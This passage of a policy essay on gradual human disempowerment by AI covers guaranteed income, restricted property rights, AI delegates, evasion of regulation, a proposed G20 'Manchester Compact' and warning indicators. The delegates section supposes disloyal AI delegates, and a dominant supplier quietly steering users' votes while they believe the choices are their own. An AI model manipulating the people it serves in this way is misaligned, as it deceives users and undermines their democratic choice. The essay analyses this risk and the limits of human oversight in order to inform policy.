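Korinek's guaranteed income would not have to grow with the economy, because technology may make a basic standard of living cheaper. It would have to keep up with the prices of what people need. If food and rent cost $800 a month, a payment of $1,000 is enough. If machines bid up the price of land until food and rent cost $1,600, the same payment would fall $600 short, even if entertainment had become free and the official inflation rate were zero.

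This income would prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as someone paid it. It would do nothing about relative disempowerment, and it would make people depend on whoever paid it.

Some property could be reserved for people. Korinek proposes "restricted property rights", which might mean a plot of land that a person can use or rent out but never sell. The woman who owned her vegetable plot could then rent it to a data centre without losing it for good. The economy would produce somewhat less, because some people would grow vegetables on land that machines could use more profitably.

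The restriction has to cover more than sales. A company that paid the owner in advance for a 99-year lease would come close to owning the land, and she might spend the money within a few years. Restrictions can also expire. After 1887, the United States divided much of the land on Native American reservations into individual plots, which the owners could not sell, usually for 25 years. Congress later made it easier to end the restriction early, and by 1934 Native owners had lost about 27 million acres of these plots through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud.

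### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would argue faithfully for each person's interests, fast enough to keep up with other machines. Delegates could read proposed laws for citizens and give shareholders more influence over companies. Small shareholders rarely find it worth investigating a wasteful manager, but their delegates could do it for a few cents each and vote together to dismiss the manager, whether human or AI.

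But the delegates would have to be loyal, and a person may be unable to tell whether hers is. If she follows its advice on every vote for ten years, it in effect decides how she votes, whether or not it serves her interests. The risk is greater if a few companies supply nearly everyone. A supplier with 60% of the market could swing most elections with a small change to its software, and its users might think they had changed their own minds. People would need a real choice of suppliers, independent tests of loyalty, and enough knowledge of politics to disagree with their delegate sometimes.

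### Competition between countries and the reward for evasion

All these limits sacrifice something valuable, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the larger the sacrifice, the greater the reward for evading the limit. Suppose a company can evade a rule by moving or hiding its AI, at a cost of 5% of its profits. It will probably obey a rule that costs it 2% and evade one that costs it 30%. A modest token tax might therefore last, but companies would constantly evade a rule that made every large investment wait for human approval.

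Countries that keep people in charge could also fall behind. Suppose two economies start at the same size. If one keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 8%, the second will be about four times as large as the first after 30 years. The countries where people had the least control would then be the most powerful. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

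An effective agreement would need to include the countries that make and host most advanced chips. These countries would have to agree on a minimum tax and on which companies need a human controller, and they would have to inspect one another's data centres. They would also need a way to deal with outsiders, such as refusing to let ownerless companies from non-member countries sell to their citizens or own their land.

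Tax agreements show how hard it is to get countries to act together. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, but the United States later won an exemption for its own. It had also threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of willing countries could still act first, since the European Union passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition. A token tax would suit such a group fairly well because companies would owe it wherever their customers are, but requiring slow human decisions would work badly because members' firms would have to compete with faster ones abroad.

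### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one principle, that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's major economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails:

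- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain will seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it passes its own AI law, though members of Parliament want stronger rules at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

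The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States, China and the European Union. But its declarations are not binding, and the first guardrail requires something that nobody can yet guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that no known method ensures that a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

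The guardrails mainly cover dangerous AI systems and their developers. They don't cover who may own companies, who receives the profits or which decisions people must make themselves. The firm that bought the farmland could satisfy all four, since its software is safe, open to inspection and does exactly what it was built to do. The principle behind the compact is broader, and governments could add rules on ownership and decisions to the compact, but as of early December 2026 it is a proposal without an agreed text.

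### Measures that would give warning

Governments would find it easier to act early if they could tell when people were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of this loss, most of which no statistics office appears to publish.

| Measure | Is anyone collecting it? |
|---|---|
| Labour share of income | Yes, every quarter in the United States |
| AI's share of output, separate from labour and other capital | No; national accounts mix it with software, equipment and profits |
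| Spending by AI systems without human approval | No |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | No; official surveys ask firms whether they use AI, not what it decides |
| Complexity of legislation | Partly; researchers can count pages and rules |

Some companies could already produce better figures. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding stock. If large firms had to report a similar comparison every year, statisticians could start to estimate AI's share of output.

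Human control over corporate decisions is harder to measure. If a board approves all 400 of its AI's proposals in a year, its records will show 400 human decisions, whether the directors agreed with every proposal or were unable to judge any of them. It would be more informative to record how often boards overruled their AI and what happened to the company afterwards.

Nobody knows how large AI's share of output or decisions can become before people lose the ability to reverse it, so even a government with good figures would not know when to act. A practical test would help. For one week each year, a town that relies on a firm's software to run its waterworks could have its own staff run them without it. If they failed, the council would know to train or hire people while it still could.
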